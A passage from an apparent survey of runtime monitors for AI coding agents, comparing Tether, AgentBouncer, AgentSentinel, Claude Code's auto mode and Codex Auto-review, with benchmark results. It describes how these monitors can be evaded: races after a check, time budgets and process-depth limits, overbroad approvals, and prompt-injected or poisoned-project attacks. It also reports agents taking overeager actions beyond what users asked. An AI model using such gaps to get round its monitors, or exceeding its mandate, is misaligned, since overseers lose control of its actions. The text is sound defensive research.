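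`try` relies mostly on OverlayFS, a part of the Linux kernel that presents two folders as one. The lower folder contains the real files, and the upper one starts out empty. When the command edits a file, OverlayFS puts the new version in the upper folder. When the command deletes a file, OverlayFS puts a marker there that hides the original. The command works with the combined result, and the real files stay unchanged. To commit, `try` moves the new versions into place and deletes the originals that have markers. To discard the changes, it abandons the upper folder.

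One of the paper's examples is a cleanup script from a language model that contains the same faulty line as the Steam updater. Under `try`, the script appears to delete almost everything. The user then gets a list of changes that begins with `/home (deleted)` and `/etc (deleted)`, and can refuse them. SaSh needed a detailed model of the shell to find this bug. `try` doesn't need one, but it reveals the bug only if the script starts in a way that triggers it.

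A second command can start from the uncommitted results of the first, so an agent could take several steps before anyone decides whether to keep their effects. Users can also keep some changes and discard others, though this may leave an inconsistent result, such as a new file whose folder is missing.

Lamprou and colleagues ran 25 workloads with and without `try`. For each one, the checksum of the whole file system afterward was the same either way. The slowdown depended mostly on how long the command ran and whether `try` also traced its system calls.

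| Workload | Time compared with running the command directly |
|---|---|
| Scripts written by ChatGPT | 1.1 to 1.9 times |
| Projects with risky Git scripts | 1.0 to 1.3 times |
| Larger shell programs, with tracing | 1.0 to 1.7 times |
| Many short runs of standard commands, with tracing | 1.7 to 8.3 times |

The remaining five workloads used commands that have their own preview mode, such as `git clean`. `try` took 4.9 to 82.6 times as long as the built-in previews, because it did the work and then discarded it, while the previews did almost nothing. It still averaged only 0.26 seconds, compared with 0.03 for the previews. Even `echo` took 165 milliseconds under `try`, nearly all of it to set up and remove the semisolate. For an agent that runs 50 commands, this overhead would add up to about eight seconds, which is tolerable if the agent also waits for a model between commands.

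Wang and Zheng's Sandlock, the sandbox described earlier, also lets the harness commit, discard or keep a command's file changes. One version can limit how much disk space the changes take up.

However, `try` on its own is not a security monitor. Lamprou and colleagues designed it to guard against mistakes and accidents, not programs that deliberately try to bypass it. The only network control listed for it is switching the network off. *ShellVis* (2026), a programming tool whose sandbox follows the same approach, doesn't confine network requests. With `try`, a person normally decides whether to keep the changes, but the list of changes can be long enough to overwhelm them. An add-on uses a language model to summarize the list.

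### From system calls to actions

Tether replaces the person with a policy. Its execution engine, Isolate, uses the same kind of file layer as `try` and adds a network proxy and a system-call tracer. This use demands more of the design because Sistla and colleagues assume a hostile agent, although they exclude sandbox escapes from their threat model.

The tracer produces a long list of system calls that make little sense individually. Suppose the agent runs `cat /srv/inventory.csv | sort > /work/sorted.csv`, which sorts the inventory into another file. A simplified trace might look like this:

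```
cat     openat("/srv/inventory.csv") = 3
cat     read(3)
cat     write(1)
sort    read(0)
sort    write(1)
```

The numbers are file descriptors, which a process uses to refer to its open files and connections. Both programs write to descriptor 1, but for `cat` it leads to the pipe between them, and for `sort` it leads to `sorted.csv`. Isolate determines this by reconstructing which process started which and tracking all descriptors as processes open, duplicate and redirect them.

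Isolate then keeps a set of source files for each process. When `cat` reads the inventory, Isolate adds the inventory to `cat`'s set, and that set passes through the pipe to `sort`. So when `sort` writes to `sorted.csv`, Isolate records a copy from the inventory to that file.

For network traffic, Isolate combines the system calls, which contain only a numeric address, with the proxy's record of the request. It reports both the address and any domain name, so a false name can't hide the real destination. It also leaves some routine activity out of the report, such as reads of the standard system files that every program needs when it starts.

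The result is a sequence of abstract actions, of which there are 11. Each one updates Tether's state, which has three parts:

- the context label *T*, for everything the model has seen
- the privilege level *P*, which is either User or Admin
- a label σ(*x*) for the contents of each file or network address *x*, along with labels for details such as its size and location

| What Isolate observes | Action | Change to the state |
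|---|---|---|
| A process prints data from file *f*, or reads *f* without passing the data on | `read` | *T* becomes *T* ⊔ σ(*f*) |
| A process prints a response from site *n* | `recvNet` | *T* becomes *T* ⊔ σ(*n*) |
| A process that has read no files writes to *f* | `write` | σ(*f*) becomes σ(*f*) ⊔ *T* |
| A process that has read one file, *s*, overwrites *d* | `copy` | σ(*d*) becomes σ(*s*) ⊔ loc(*d*) |
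| A process combines several files in *d*, or adds to the end of *d* | `concatenate` | σ(*d*) becomes the join of all the sources' labels and loc(*d*) |
| A process saves a response from *n* in *d* | `downloadNet` | σ(*d*) becomes σ(*n*) ⊔ loc(*d*) |
| A process creates *f* | `create` | σ(*f*) becomes *T* |
| A process deletes *f* | `delete` | σ(*f*) becomes the lowest label |
| A process that has read files sends data | `uploadNet`, once for each file | None |
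| A process that has read no files sends data | `sendNet` | None |
| A process gains administrator rights | `escalatePrivilege` | *P* becomes Admin |

The symbol ⊔ is the join from Denning's model, and loc(*d*) is the location label of the folder that contains *d*.

Under these rules, copying doesn't affect the context label, which is their most useful feature. If a command moves Sensitive data from one file to another without printing it, the model hasn't seen the data, so there is no reason to restrict everything the model does afterwards. The `copy` rule also replaces the destination's old label. If the agent overwrites a Sensitive file with a Public template, the file becomes Public, whereas ActPlane requires a separate step to clear the label. Appending the template leaves the file Sensitive, because the old contents remain and count as a source.

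### The verdict on each upload

The policy is a set of rules about actions. The rule that matters for the server inventory allows `uploadNet` only if the file's label is no higher than Public. If several rules apply to an action, one denial blocks it.

At the start, the inventory is Sensitive, and the report, its folder and the model's context are Public. The agent then runs the same three commands.

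| Command | Abstract action | Context label *T* | Label of the report | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | `uploadNet`(report, site) | Public | Public | Allow |
| Copy the inventory over the report | `copy`(inventory, report) | Public | Public, then Sensitive | Allow |
| Upload the report again | `uploadNet`(report, site) | Public | Sensitive | Deny |

In the second step, the report's new label is Sensitive ⊔ Public, which is Sensitive. In the third, `curl` opens the report and tries to send it. The proxy holds the request during the policy check, which requires Sensitive ≤ Public. That condition is false, so the proxy drops the request, Isolate discards any file changes, and no labels change. The privilege level is User throughout.

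Tether's full policy is stricter than this rule. Before an upload, it joins the file's label with the context label, because the model could put what it has seen into the request. None of the 11 actions lowers *T*, so once a local check has printed part of the inventory, even the original report can't go to the outside site. Sistla and colleagues could add a declassification action but left it out because their tests didn't need one, though the company in the example might well need it.

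The full policy has a second set of labels, Trusted and Untrusted, for integrity. For example, it denies administrator rights once the model has received any Untrusted, Sensitive or Secret data.

### What the proofs cover

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The monitor runs the same definitions that the proofs are about, so nobody has to translate the policy from one form to another.

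Some of the proofs apply to every policy in the language. They prove that adding a permissive rule can't cancel a denial by an existing rule, that the order of the rules doesn't matter, and that a denied action leaves the state unchanged. A policy can also require another policy, in which case nothing in the first can override a denial by the second. A company could use this to impose a base policy that teams can tighten but not relax.

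Sistla and colleagues also proved seven properties of the particular policy used in the tests, which has 24 rules and many lists of exceptions. The properties hold for any starting state and any number of actions. One is that if the model starts without Secret data, such data never enters its context. The main part of the proof shows that if *T* is at most Sensitive, it stays that way after any allowed action. Only `read` and `recvNet` can change *T*, and the policy denies both when the source's label is higher than Sensitive. An allowed `read` or `recvNet` therefore joins two labels that are each at most Sensitive, so the new *T* is at most Sensitive too. This is true of every step, so it is true of a sequence of any length. The full proof also has to show that Secret data can't lose its label on the way.

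A language model writes these proofs, and Lean rejects any proof with a faulty step. If the model can't prove a property, it looks for a sequence of actions that violates the property. People still have to choose the right properties, though a statement such as "Secret data never reaches the model" is much easier to review than 24 rules with exceptions.

The proofs are all about abstract actions and don't show that Isolate translates system calls into the right actions. Tether is more likely to fail in that translation. Linux has many ways to move data between files. If Isolate missed one of them, the inventory could end up in a file that Tether still labeled Public, and the policy would allow the upload even though the proofs are correct.

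Sistla and colleagues looked for such gaps by fuzzing, which means testing with large numbers of generated inputs. Their fuzzer generates a sequence of file operations and calculates the correct labels and verdict. It then carries out each operation with a randomly chosen method, such as a standard command, a chain of pipes or a direct transfer inside the kernel. If Tether's result differs from the calculated one, the fuzzer has found a bug. Tether also blocks a few interfaces, including `io_uring`, that move data without the usual read and write calls.

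The researchers also had an AI agent try to get past the monitor in ten tasks, with up to 15 rounds per task. The attack success rate fell from 40 percent to zero over three versions of Tether as they fixed the gaps the agent found. Each fix removes a specific cause, an advantage over adjusting a language model's prompt. But the zero percent result is for one attacking model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on ten tasks, after repairs prompted by the same kind of test. As Anderson warned about tiger teams, failing to break in doesn't show that no gaps remain.

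### How Tether compares with Claude Code's auto mode

The main test replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest has 88 system-administration tasks, and LinuxArena has more than 340 software-engineering tasks in 10 realistic environments. The agent did only its main task in the harmless runs and also pursued a harmful side task in the attack runs.

Sistla and colleagues ran Claude Code's model-based auto mode on the same recordings, first with its default rules and then with Tether's policy and lists added to its instructions.

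| Monitor | Attack runs blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | Attack runs blocked, LinuxArena | Harmless runs wrongly blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | Harmless runs wrongly blocked, LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 145 of 145 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| Auto mode, default rules | 173 of 199 | 142 of 145 | 77 of 218 (35.3%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| Auto mode, Tether's policy | 164 of 199 | 143 of 145 | 32 of 218 (14.7%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

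Altogether, Tether blocked all 344 attack runs and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7 percent. Auto mode with its default rules blocked 91.6 percent of the attacks and 9.7 percent of the harmless runs. With Tether's policy, auto mode blocked 89.2 percent of the attacks and 3.5 percent of the harmless runs.

Most of auto mode's false positives under its default rules were file edits that the task explicitly allowed. Adding the policy corrected many of these, but the model was inconsistent about requests to sites that weren't on the policy's list. In both configurations, the model missed attacks inside scripts because the command line didn't show what the scripts would do. It could also reach different verdicts on the same run.

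The monitors differ much less on LinuxArena, where auto mode with Tether's policy missed only two attacks and wrongly blocked about a third as many harmless runs as Tether. Auto mode used Claude Sonnet 5 in these tests, and another model might do better or worse.

Of Tether's 74 false positives, 50 were edits to protected system files that the task hadn't asked for, often while installing a package, and seven were requests to sites that the task didn't mention. Sistla and colleagues consider these 57 refusals correct under the policy and suggest asking the user instead of refusing. That is reasonable, but someone whose installation fails halfway through a task would probably call the refusal a false alarm. The other 17 were the broad file searches described earlier. If only those count as errors, the false positive rate is 1.1 percent.

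The perfect score on attacks depends heavily on which runs the researchers included. They left out runs that they couldn't replay or whose outside services they couldn't imitate. From the rest, they kept only those in which every action ran in the foreground, was visible to the tracer and had a meaning Tether could model. This excluded runs with background processes or database queries, and attacks that break no rule about data flow or protected files, such as harmful changes to code the agent was allowed to edit. The result therefore shows that Tether works where its model applies, but not that it would stop every attack in these benchmarks. The selection also affects the comparison, because it removed attacks that can be detected only by understanding content, where a language model should have an advantage.

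The researchers also refined the policy on benchmark traces. A language model proposed a version, they tested it on the traces, and they repeated this until the policy no longer blocked too many harmless runs and still satisfied the seven properties. They adjusted the labels and lists for each task using only the description of the main task, so the settings didn't reveal the attacks. But they report no separate set of tasks that weren't used to refine the policy. A company that wrote a policy for its own servers should expect it to block more harmless runs at first.

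Because the runs were recordings, the agents also couldn't respond to a refusal by finishing the task another way or by looking for a gap in the enforcement.

Even a false-alarm rate of 4.7 percent could be a nuisance. Suppose one run in 1,000 is an attack. Tether would catch it, but would also block about 46 of the other 999, so only about 2 percent of its alarms would be real. Sistla and colleagues make the same general point, and hope that more precise actions will reduce false alarms.

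### Tracing, encryption and requests already sent

Isolate uses `strace`, a standard Linux tracing tool. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that it slowed their experiments but don't say by how much. The figures for `try` are probably a lower limit for Tether, because `try` saves time by tracing mainly file opens, while Tether must also trace each read and write. A tracer based on eBPF, like ActPlane's, should be much faster.

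Another gap in the prototype is that Isolate decrypts web requests only for the imitation services in the tests. To decrypt requests to real sites, it would need a proxy like the one in OpenShell. This gap affects the inventory rule less than it would affect a content scanner, because the rule depends on which files the process has read and where the data is going, not on the text of the request.

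The hardest limit is that requests can't be undone once they have been sent. File changes can wait until the command ends, but a program that contacts a website usually needs the answer before it can continue. Isolate therefore checks each request against everything the command has done so far, then forwards or drops it. Suppose a script creates a ticket on an approved site and then tries to edit a protected file. Tether would discard the script's file changes, but the ticket would still exist. If the agent then corrected the script and reran it, there would be two tickets.

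Sun and colleagues propose holding such requests until the end, which would avoid this but would require a proxy that can imitate each service convincingly. For a payment or an email, it may be simpler to make the agent send the request in a separate command, after its file changes have passed. The policy can then refuse the request before it is sent, but after that, whether it can be reversed depends on the service that received it.

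## Can a language model judge each system call as it happens?

Some decisions depend on what the user asked for, which neither a file path nor a data label records. For example, the file `~/.bashrc` contains commands that a user's shell runs each time it starts. If the user wants a new program available in every terminal, adding a line to this file is normal. If the user only wants an update to a README, the same write is suspicious, because an attacker's line would run again whenever the user opened a terminal. A fixed rule has to allow both writes or refuse both, while a language model can read the request and treat them differently.

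Existing systems differ in what they give the model to judge and in when they can intervene.

| Design | What the model judges | When the system can act | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing commands | The proposed command and parts of the conversation | Before the command starts | Claude Code's auto mode, Codex's Auto-review |
| Watching events | Traced events, such as a file deletion | Once it detects an event, by killing the process | AgentSentinel |
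| Holding system calls | Each call, along with the task and the command | Before the kernel carries out the call | AgentBouncer |

### Judging the command before it runs

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explains that Anthropic built auto mode because users who have to approve every action soon stop reading the requests. Claude Code first allows actions it treats as low-risk, such as reading files and editing the current project. It sends most shell commands to a classifier, a language model with instructions about what to block. The classifier first answers only yes or no, and leans toward blocking. If it decides to block, it considers the action again, this time reasoning in writing.

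The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to get a call approved, and the output because injected instructions usually arrive there. If a file contains an instruction to post passwords to some address, the classifier doesn't receive the file's text, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask for the upload. Without the output, though, the classifier lacks the context to judge some calls. If the agent cancels a job by number, the classifier can't check whether the number came from an earlier search or the agent made it up.

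*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. In Codex, most actions run inside the sandbox without review, and a second agent judges requests to go beyond it. Of 10,000 actions in an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the rest and refused seven. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer also receives tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, and can run read-only checks. This gives it context that Anthropic's classifier lacks, but also gives an attacker more ways to influence it.

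Both companies have published error rates:

| System | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% missed |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% missed |
| Auto-review | Real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved | 0.9% refused |
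| Auto-review | Synthetic actions that went beyond the user's request | 9.7% missed |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections aimed at running code, stealing secrets or uploading data | 0.7% missed |

The test sets differ too much to rank the two systems. The 17 percent miss rate also comes from only about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated a vague request as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The second stage reduced wrongful blocks from 8.5 to 0.4 percent but raised the miss rate on these 52 actions from 6.6 to 17 percent.

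People may be much worse than a model at catching dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one request to run a clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers refused 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The experiment probably exaggerates the gap, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose.

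That article also reports a prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned. The results for Anthropic's models show little about how well the classifier stops attacks, because almost all attacks failed without it. Only 0.09 percent succeeded with permission checks bypassed, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the attack success rate was 19.03 percent with full access and 5.83 percent with Auto-review, which OpenAI has since updated.

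Even a better model can't determine from a command's text what a hidden script will do, which is why auto mode missed some attacks in the comparison with Tether. Its classifier is instructed to evaluate scripts that the agent wrote during the session, but a malicious script may already be on the disk when the session starts.

### Watching events and killing the process

*AgentSentinel* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the model information about a command's effects. Its 16 probes in the Linux kernel report when a process starts or kills another, opens, deletes or renames a file, or uses the network. When a sensitive event occurs, AgentSentinel suspends the process. It decides many cases using fixed rules and earlier verdicts. The model judges the rest, using a summary of the task and a record of which process started which. AgentSentinel then resumes the process or kills it.

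The kernel events made a large difference in the researchers' own test of 60 attack scenarios. AgentSentinel defended successfully in 79.6 percent, averaged over four models, compared with 29.2 percent for a version without system tracing. In one case, the agent used an unfamiliar program to view a file. The program was a script that executed whatever it received as an argument, and this was visible in the trace but not in the command.

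AgentSentinel limits delays in two ways that an attacker could exploit. It stops checking a process once reviews have used up a time budget (110 seconds in the tests). It also doesn't check processes too far down the chain from the agent. With a limit of four levels, it missed attacks carried out at the fifth.

A language model judge may also act too late. Hu and colleagues say that AgentSentinel halts a sensitive operation until the review is complete, but tests reported in *AgentBouncer* contradict this. In one attack, a tool presented as a way to check a code change also deleted `/etc/gshadow`, a system file containing group passwords. AgentSentinel correctly judged the deletion harmful and killed the process, but the file was already gone. In 24 attacks, all of the harm occurred even though AgentSentinel killed the process, and in another 37, part of it did.

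### Holding each call until the model has judged it

AgentBouncer, developed at the CISPA research center in Germany, uses seccomp's user notification to hold a system call while a separate process decides whether to allow it. AgentBouncer first turns the call into an access request with an operation, a resource and, for files, an access mode. It reduces the kernel's many file-opening flags to "read" and "write". For example, `open("/dev/null", O_WRONLY)` becomes a request to open `/dev/null` for writing.

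It then goes through four steps until one gives an answer:

1. If the model has already judged the same request during this task, reuse the verdict.
2. If the preset profile covers the request, follow the profile.
3. If the model has approved a parent folder that covers the request, allow it.
4. Otherwise, ask the model.

The default profile has 60 entries, all of them permissions. They let tools run standard system programs, read shared libraries and stop processes they started. Users can add refusals, which override permissions. The researchers left refusals out of the default profile to avoid fitting it to the test attacks, although their instructions to the model name some common targets, such as `/etc/shadow` and SSH keys.

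The model receives the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's stated reason for the call, and the access request. It judges whether the task needs the access and whether the access is safe. It should refuse an unsafe request even if it seems necessary, and allow a safe one that the task clearly needs. In other cases, the less obvious the need, the surer the model has to be that the access is safe. For example, writing a trial script in a temporary folder should be allowed because it is harmless, even if the script might not be useful. Judging requests only by necessity would block much of the exploration that programming requires.

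When the model approves a request, it can extend the approval to a parent folder. For instance, if the testing tool `pytest` starts writing temporary files, the model can allow writes to the whole temporary folder so the next file doesn't need another review. The approval covers only that kind of access and ends with the task.

AgentBouncer blocks direct connections to other machines and sends all network traffic through a proxy. The proxy decrypts web requests and gives the model each request's method, full address and body, so the model can read what a program is about to upload. For other kinds of connection, the model receives only the destination and port.

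When a system call is refused, the program gets an ordinary permission error and the agent gets a note about the refusal. Many programs can continue after such an error. For example, `ls` reads `/etc/passwd` to turn user numbers into names, and prints the numbers if it can't read the file.

### How 28,000 decisions become eight

During an average programming task without an attack, AgentBouncer made 28,167 decisions:

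| Source of the decision | Share | Decisions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Preset profile | 96.69% | About 27,235 |
| Earlier verdicts and approved folders | 3.28% | About 924 |
| Language model | 0.03% | 7.8 |

Each call to the model took about 3.3 seconds and cost $0.00048. Sending it every request would have taken more than 25 hours and cost about $13 per task. With an average of 7.8 calls per task, the model took about 25 seconds and cost less than half a cent. The average task took 47 seconds longer, going from 60 to 108 seconds, so the model accounts for only about half the delay. Intercepting the other system calls and running the proxy presumably account for much of the rest.

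Reusing approvals carries some risk. In one test, the model let `grep` read a processor setting and approved all of `/sys`, a folder of system information. A malicious tool later read another setting there without review. An attacker could also change a script after the model had approved running it, although the new version would still need permission for any new file or network access.

### The test of 340 attacks

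The researchers combined 85 harmful goals, such as stealing data or changing system files, with bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark based on real software projects. They delivered each goal by four routes:

- **Prompt injection:** the task description includes a harmful command, presented as a setup step.
- **Malicious tool:** a tool does what it promises and also carries out the attack.
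- **Planted script:** the task description tells the agent to run a harmful script that is already on the machine.
- **Poisoned project:** the attack starts when the agent runs the project's tests or imports its code.

They compared AgentBouncer with AgentSentinel, AgentSpec's hand-written rules, DRIFT, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. They tested Llama Guard in two setups, one that checked the initial prompt and one that checked every tool call. The first table gives the attack success rates.

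| Monitor | Prompt injection | Malicious tool | Planted script | Poisoned project | All 340 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.65% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.41% |
| Llama Guard, prompt only | 50.59% | 100% | 87.06% | 98.82% | 84.12% |
| DRIFT | 34.12% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83.53% |
| AgentSentinel | 16.47% | 50.59% | 25.88% | 42.35% | 33.82% |
| AgentSpec | 5.88% | 89.41% | 0% | 20.00% | 28.82% |
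| Llama Guard, every tool call | 0% | 12.94% | 15.29% | 17.65% | 11.47% |
| AgentBouncer | 12.94% | 7.06% | 15.29% | 7.06% | 10.59% |

The second covers the same tasks without an attack.

| Monitor | Tasks completed | Harmless tool calls that failed because of the monitor | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.47% | None | None |
| Llama Guard, prompt only | 75.29% | Not applicable | None |
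| DRIFT | 67.06% | 1.04% | More than AgentBouncer |
| AgentSentinel | 76.47% | 2.48% | About 213 s |
| AgentSpec | 63.53% | 25.87% | None |
| Llama Guard, every tool call | 1.18% | 71.57% | More than AgentBouncer |
| AgentBouncer | 72.94% | 0.25% | 47 s |

Llama Guard, when run on every tool call, was the only defense that came close to AgentBouncer's attack success rate, because it blocked nearly all useful work. AgentSpec stopped every planted script, but only because one of its rules forbids running Python, which the agent also needs to test its code. DRIFT missed every attack that arrived through a tool, script or project. AgentSentinel acted too late in many cases and couldn't read web requests. In 100 network attacks, AgentSentinel classified the attacker's connection as safe 32 times, and AgentBouncer did so twice.

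The small differences in completed tasks mean little, because one task accounts for 1.2 percentage points, but AgentBouncer caused very few failures. It wrongly refused at least one request in 3.42 percent of harmless tool calls, but most of the affected programs, like `ls`, kept running without the access.

The overall attack success rate was 10.59 percent, but all 36 successes were in 6 of the 17 categories. Most were actions that weren't clearly harmful on their own, such as reading a possibly sensitive file without sending it anywhere. When one attack tried to read a security configuration file and upload it, the model usually allowed the read but always refused the upload.

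Five of the 20 attacks on `~/.bashrc` succeeded, which is more worrying. The access request showed that a program was trying to write to the file, but not what it would write. Information about the task is therefore not always enough to judge a request, even in the sort of case that best justifies using a model. Including the new text in the access request could help.

AgentBouncer's developers ran these comparisons themselves, with one agent, and had to adapt AgentSpec and DRIFT to a shell. The attack goals came from an existing collection, so they weren't designed to exploit AgentBouncer's weaknesses. When the developers replaced GPT-5.6 Luna with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as both agent and judge, the attack success rate was 7.65 percent, so the result doesn't depend on one company's model.

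### What happens without the model

In another test, the researchers removed the model and refused every request that the profile didn't cover. No attack succeeded, but the share of completed tasks fell from 72.94 to 8.24 percent because the agent couldn't save changes to the project's code. It could still complete some tasks only because the benchmark accepts a patch without the agent applying it.

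This shows that the 60 entries can't work alone, but it is weak evidence against fixed rules in general. An ordinary sandbox would have prevented most of these failures by letting the coding agent edit its project, and it would have protected `/etc/gshadow` without a model. A fairer comparison would use a sandbox that permits downloads from package sites and changes to the project and temporary folders. A model should have a larger advantage when an agent's tasks vary widely, because a fixed policy broad enough for all of them would permit some harmful actions during each one.

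### Can a judge that makes mistakes enforce a policy?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects to using a language model as a reference monitor because nobody can state exactly which actions the model will allow and when, or prove that it enforces the policy. OpenAI's testers found ways to get harmful commands past Auto-review, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such systems to provide firm guarantees.

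AgentBouncer withholds tool outputs from its model, but an attacker can still influence the task description and the agent's stated reason. Attacks through the two routes that put text in the task description succeeded 14.12 percent of the time, compared with 7.06 percent for the other two, though mostly with actions that weren't clearly harmful. The agent's reason could be a greater weakness. Anthropic found that its classifier caught fewer overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and tool outputs. AgentBouncer is designed for an agent that can make mistakes or be manipulated but isn't malicious, so the test is weak evidence of how it would handle an agent that deliberately argues for a harmful action.

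Holding the call may not be enough either. AgentBouncer relies on a notification mechanism in which Wang and Zheng describe a race. Another thread can change a file name after the check. Unless the supervisor prevents this, a model that takes three seconds to answer gives an attacker plenty of time to make the change.

Without a guarantee, the agent's second upload could send out the company's server inventory. The model might recognize the inventory in the request's body and refuse, but it might not if the agent had compressed the file. The model might not even receive the request. The paper defines an access request by its operation, resource and mode. If AgentBouncer compares only those when it looks for an earlier verdict, it would reuse the first upload's approval for the second, because both go to the same address.

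The main argument for accepting such a judge is that open-ended work is otherwise often checked by a person who approves almost everything, or not checked at all. A model can also work within fixed limits. The sandbox limits what Codex can do without asking, and auto-review judges only actions that the sandbox doesn't already allow. AgentBouncer's users can add refusals that the model can't override. Anthropic has added "hard denies", a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside. This limit is weaker because the classifier still has to recognize that an action belongs in the category. For the inventory, the company would do better to enforce a label rule outside the model and leave the model to judge cases like `~/.bashrc`.

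## Who writes the policy, and how is it fitted to the task?

Tether's test policy has 24 rules, and AgentBouncer's default profile has 60 entries. Both are far shorter than a rulebook for every program on a Linux machine would be, because they describe effects instead of commands. But tracing cannot reveal that a server inventory is confidential, or that a certain website may receive status reports. Somebody has to supply those facts, and some of them change with every task.

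### What developers ask of their agents

Many software projects already keep written instructions for agents, usually in a file called `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. Zheng and colleagues, who built ActPlane, studied 84 such files from 64 popular projects as they stood in May 2026. A language model divided the files into 2,116 statements and classified them, and people checked a sample of 100. Of the statements, 1,361 (about 64 percent) were policies, which require, forbid or set a condition on something the agent does. The rest described the project.

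| What a monitor would have to check | Share of the policies | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning or way of communicating, which leaves no trace in the system | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." |
| The contents of a file | 38% | "Prefer const over let." |
| One command, file access or connection | 29% | "Never push to main directly." |
| Several events, such as their order or a flow of data | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |

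A system could therefore observe compliance with 83 percent of the policies. ActPlane covers only the last two rows, which contain 607 policies, because it doesn't read file contents. Rules about code style are better left to a linter, a program that checks source code. Policies that depend on several events are a minority, but 81 percent of the projects had at least one.

Of the 1,127 observable policies, only 26.4 percent could serve as rules as written, because they named every command and path that a monitor would need. Another 64.2 percent required knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite". The remaining 9.4 percent depended on the current task, as in "Do not update dependencies without approval." Policies about several events were the least complete, and 95 percent of them needed information from elsewhere.

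These files mostly describe how developers want their code written, so the percentages may not hold for a company's rules about confidential data. Missing information is probably a problem for those rules too, since "sensitive" is at least as vague as "the full test suite".

### From a sentence to a rule

One of the projects, Cloudflare's moltworker, tells agents never to delete data in R2, Cloudflare's cloud storage. The storage appears on the machine as an ordinary folder, so deleting a file there also deletes it from the cloud. Whoever translates the sentence has to find out which folder that is, choose the system event that counts as deletion, and decide whose deletions matter. In ActPlane's language, a lightly adapted version of the result is:

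```
source CLAUDE = exec "claude"
rule keep-bucket-files:
  block unlink "/data/moltbot/**" if CLAUDE
    because "Deleting a file here also deletes it from cloud storage."
```

The sentence left open whether emptying or overwriting a file counts as deletion, and this rule covers only `unlink`. A second rule against writing would block both, but it would also prevent the agent from saving anything in the folder. Only someone who knows how the project uses the folder can decide whether that is acceptable.

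The second example depends on the order of events. The pentagi project has a schema, a file that defines what data its programs can request, and a tool called `gqlgen` that generates code from it. If an agent changes the schema, it should run `gqlgen` again before committing. The rule, again lightly adapted, is:

```
source CLAUDE = exec "claude"
rule refresh-generated-code:
  notify exec "git" "commit" if CLAUDE
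    unless after exec "gqlgen"
    since write "**/schema.graphqls"
    because "If you edited the schema, generate the code again first."
```

Running `gqlgen` opens the gate, and a later change to the schema closes it. If the agent commits while the gate is closed, it gets a reminder. But the gate seems to start closed, so by the language's definitions, an agent that never touches the schema would get a reminder at its first commit, even though the sentence requires none in that case. The mistake does little harm here because the rule only notifies, but with `block` in place of `notify`, it would stop legitimate work.

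### Defaults from administrators

An administrator can set rules once for everyone, and users and agents can't override them. For example, Google Cloud's *Configure AI developer tools settings* describes mandatory policies for agents' terminal commands and their access to files outside the working folder. The administrator's rules should also include facts that rarely change, such as which files are confidential, because a company's security staff know these facts better than a developer in the middle of a task.

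Such a policy is hard to get right. SELinux has long let Linux administrators specify which programs may use which files. According to Sistla and colleagues, practical SELinux policies took the security community about five years to develop, though they mention the figure only in passing and give no breakdown. A mail server does much the same job every day, so its policy can eventually stop changing, but an agent may repair a website and reorganize a photo collection on the same day. Even Tether's short policy took repeated rounds of revision, and its labels still needed adjusting for each task.

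Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. An administrator who falls behind on this work will either block useful tasks or grant broad access to avoid complaints.

### Rules from the user's request

A language model could instead write a fresh policy for each task. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, propose a system, Conseca, that does this before the agent starts. The model receives the user's request, descriptions of the tools, and context that the developer has chosen to trust. In the prototype, this context includes file and folder names, email addresses, and the date, but not the text of emails or files, where an attacker might have planted instructions. Ordinary software then checks each action against the policy, so instructions injected later can't change the rules.

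In one example, Alice asks the agent to get her unread work emails and respond to any that are urgent. The model writes a constraint and a reason for each tool:

- The agent may call `send_email` if the sender matches `alice`, the recipient matches `@work.com` and the subject contains "urgent".
- It may not call `delete_email`, because the task doesn't involve deleting anything.

The same agent could have permission to delete emails an hour later if Alice asked it to clear out her trash.

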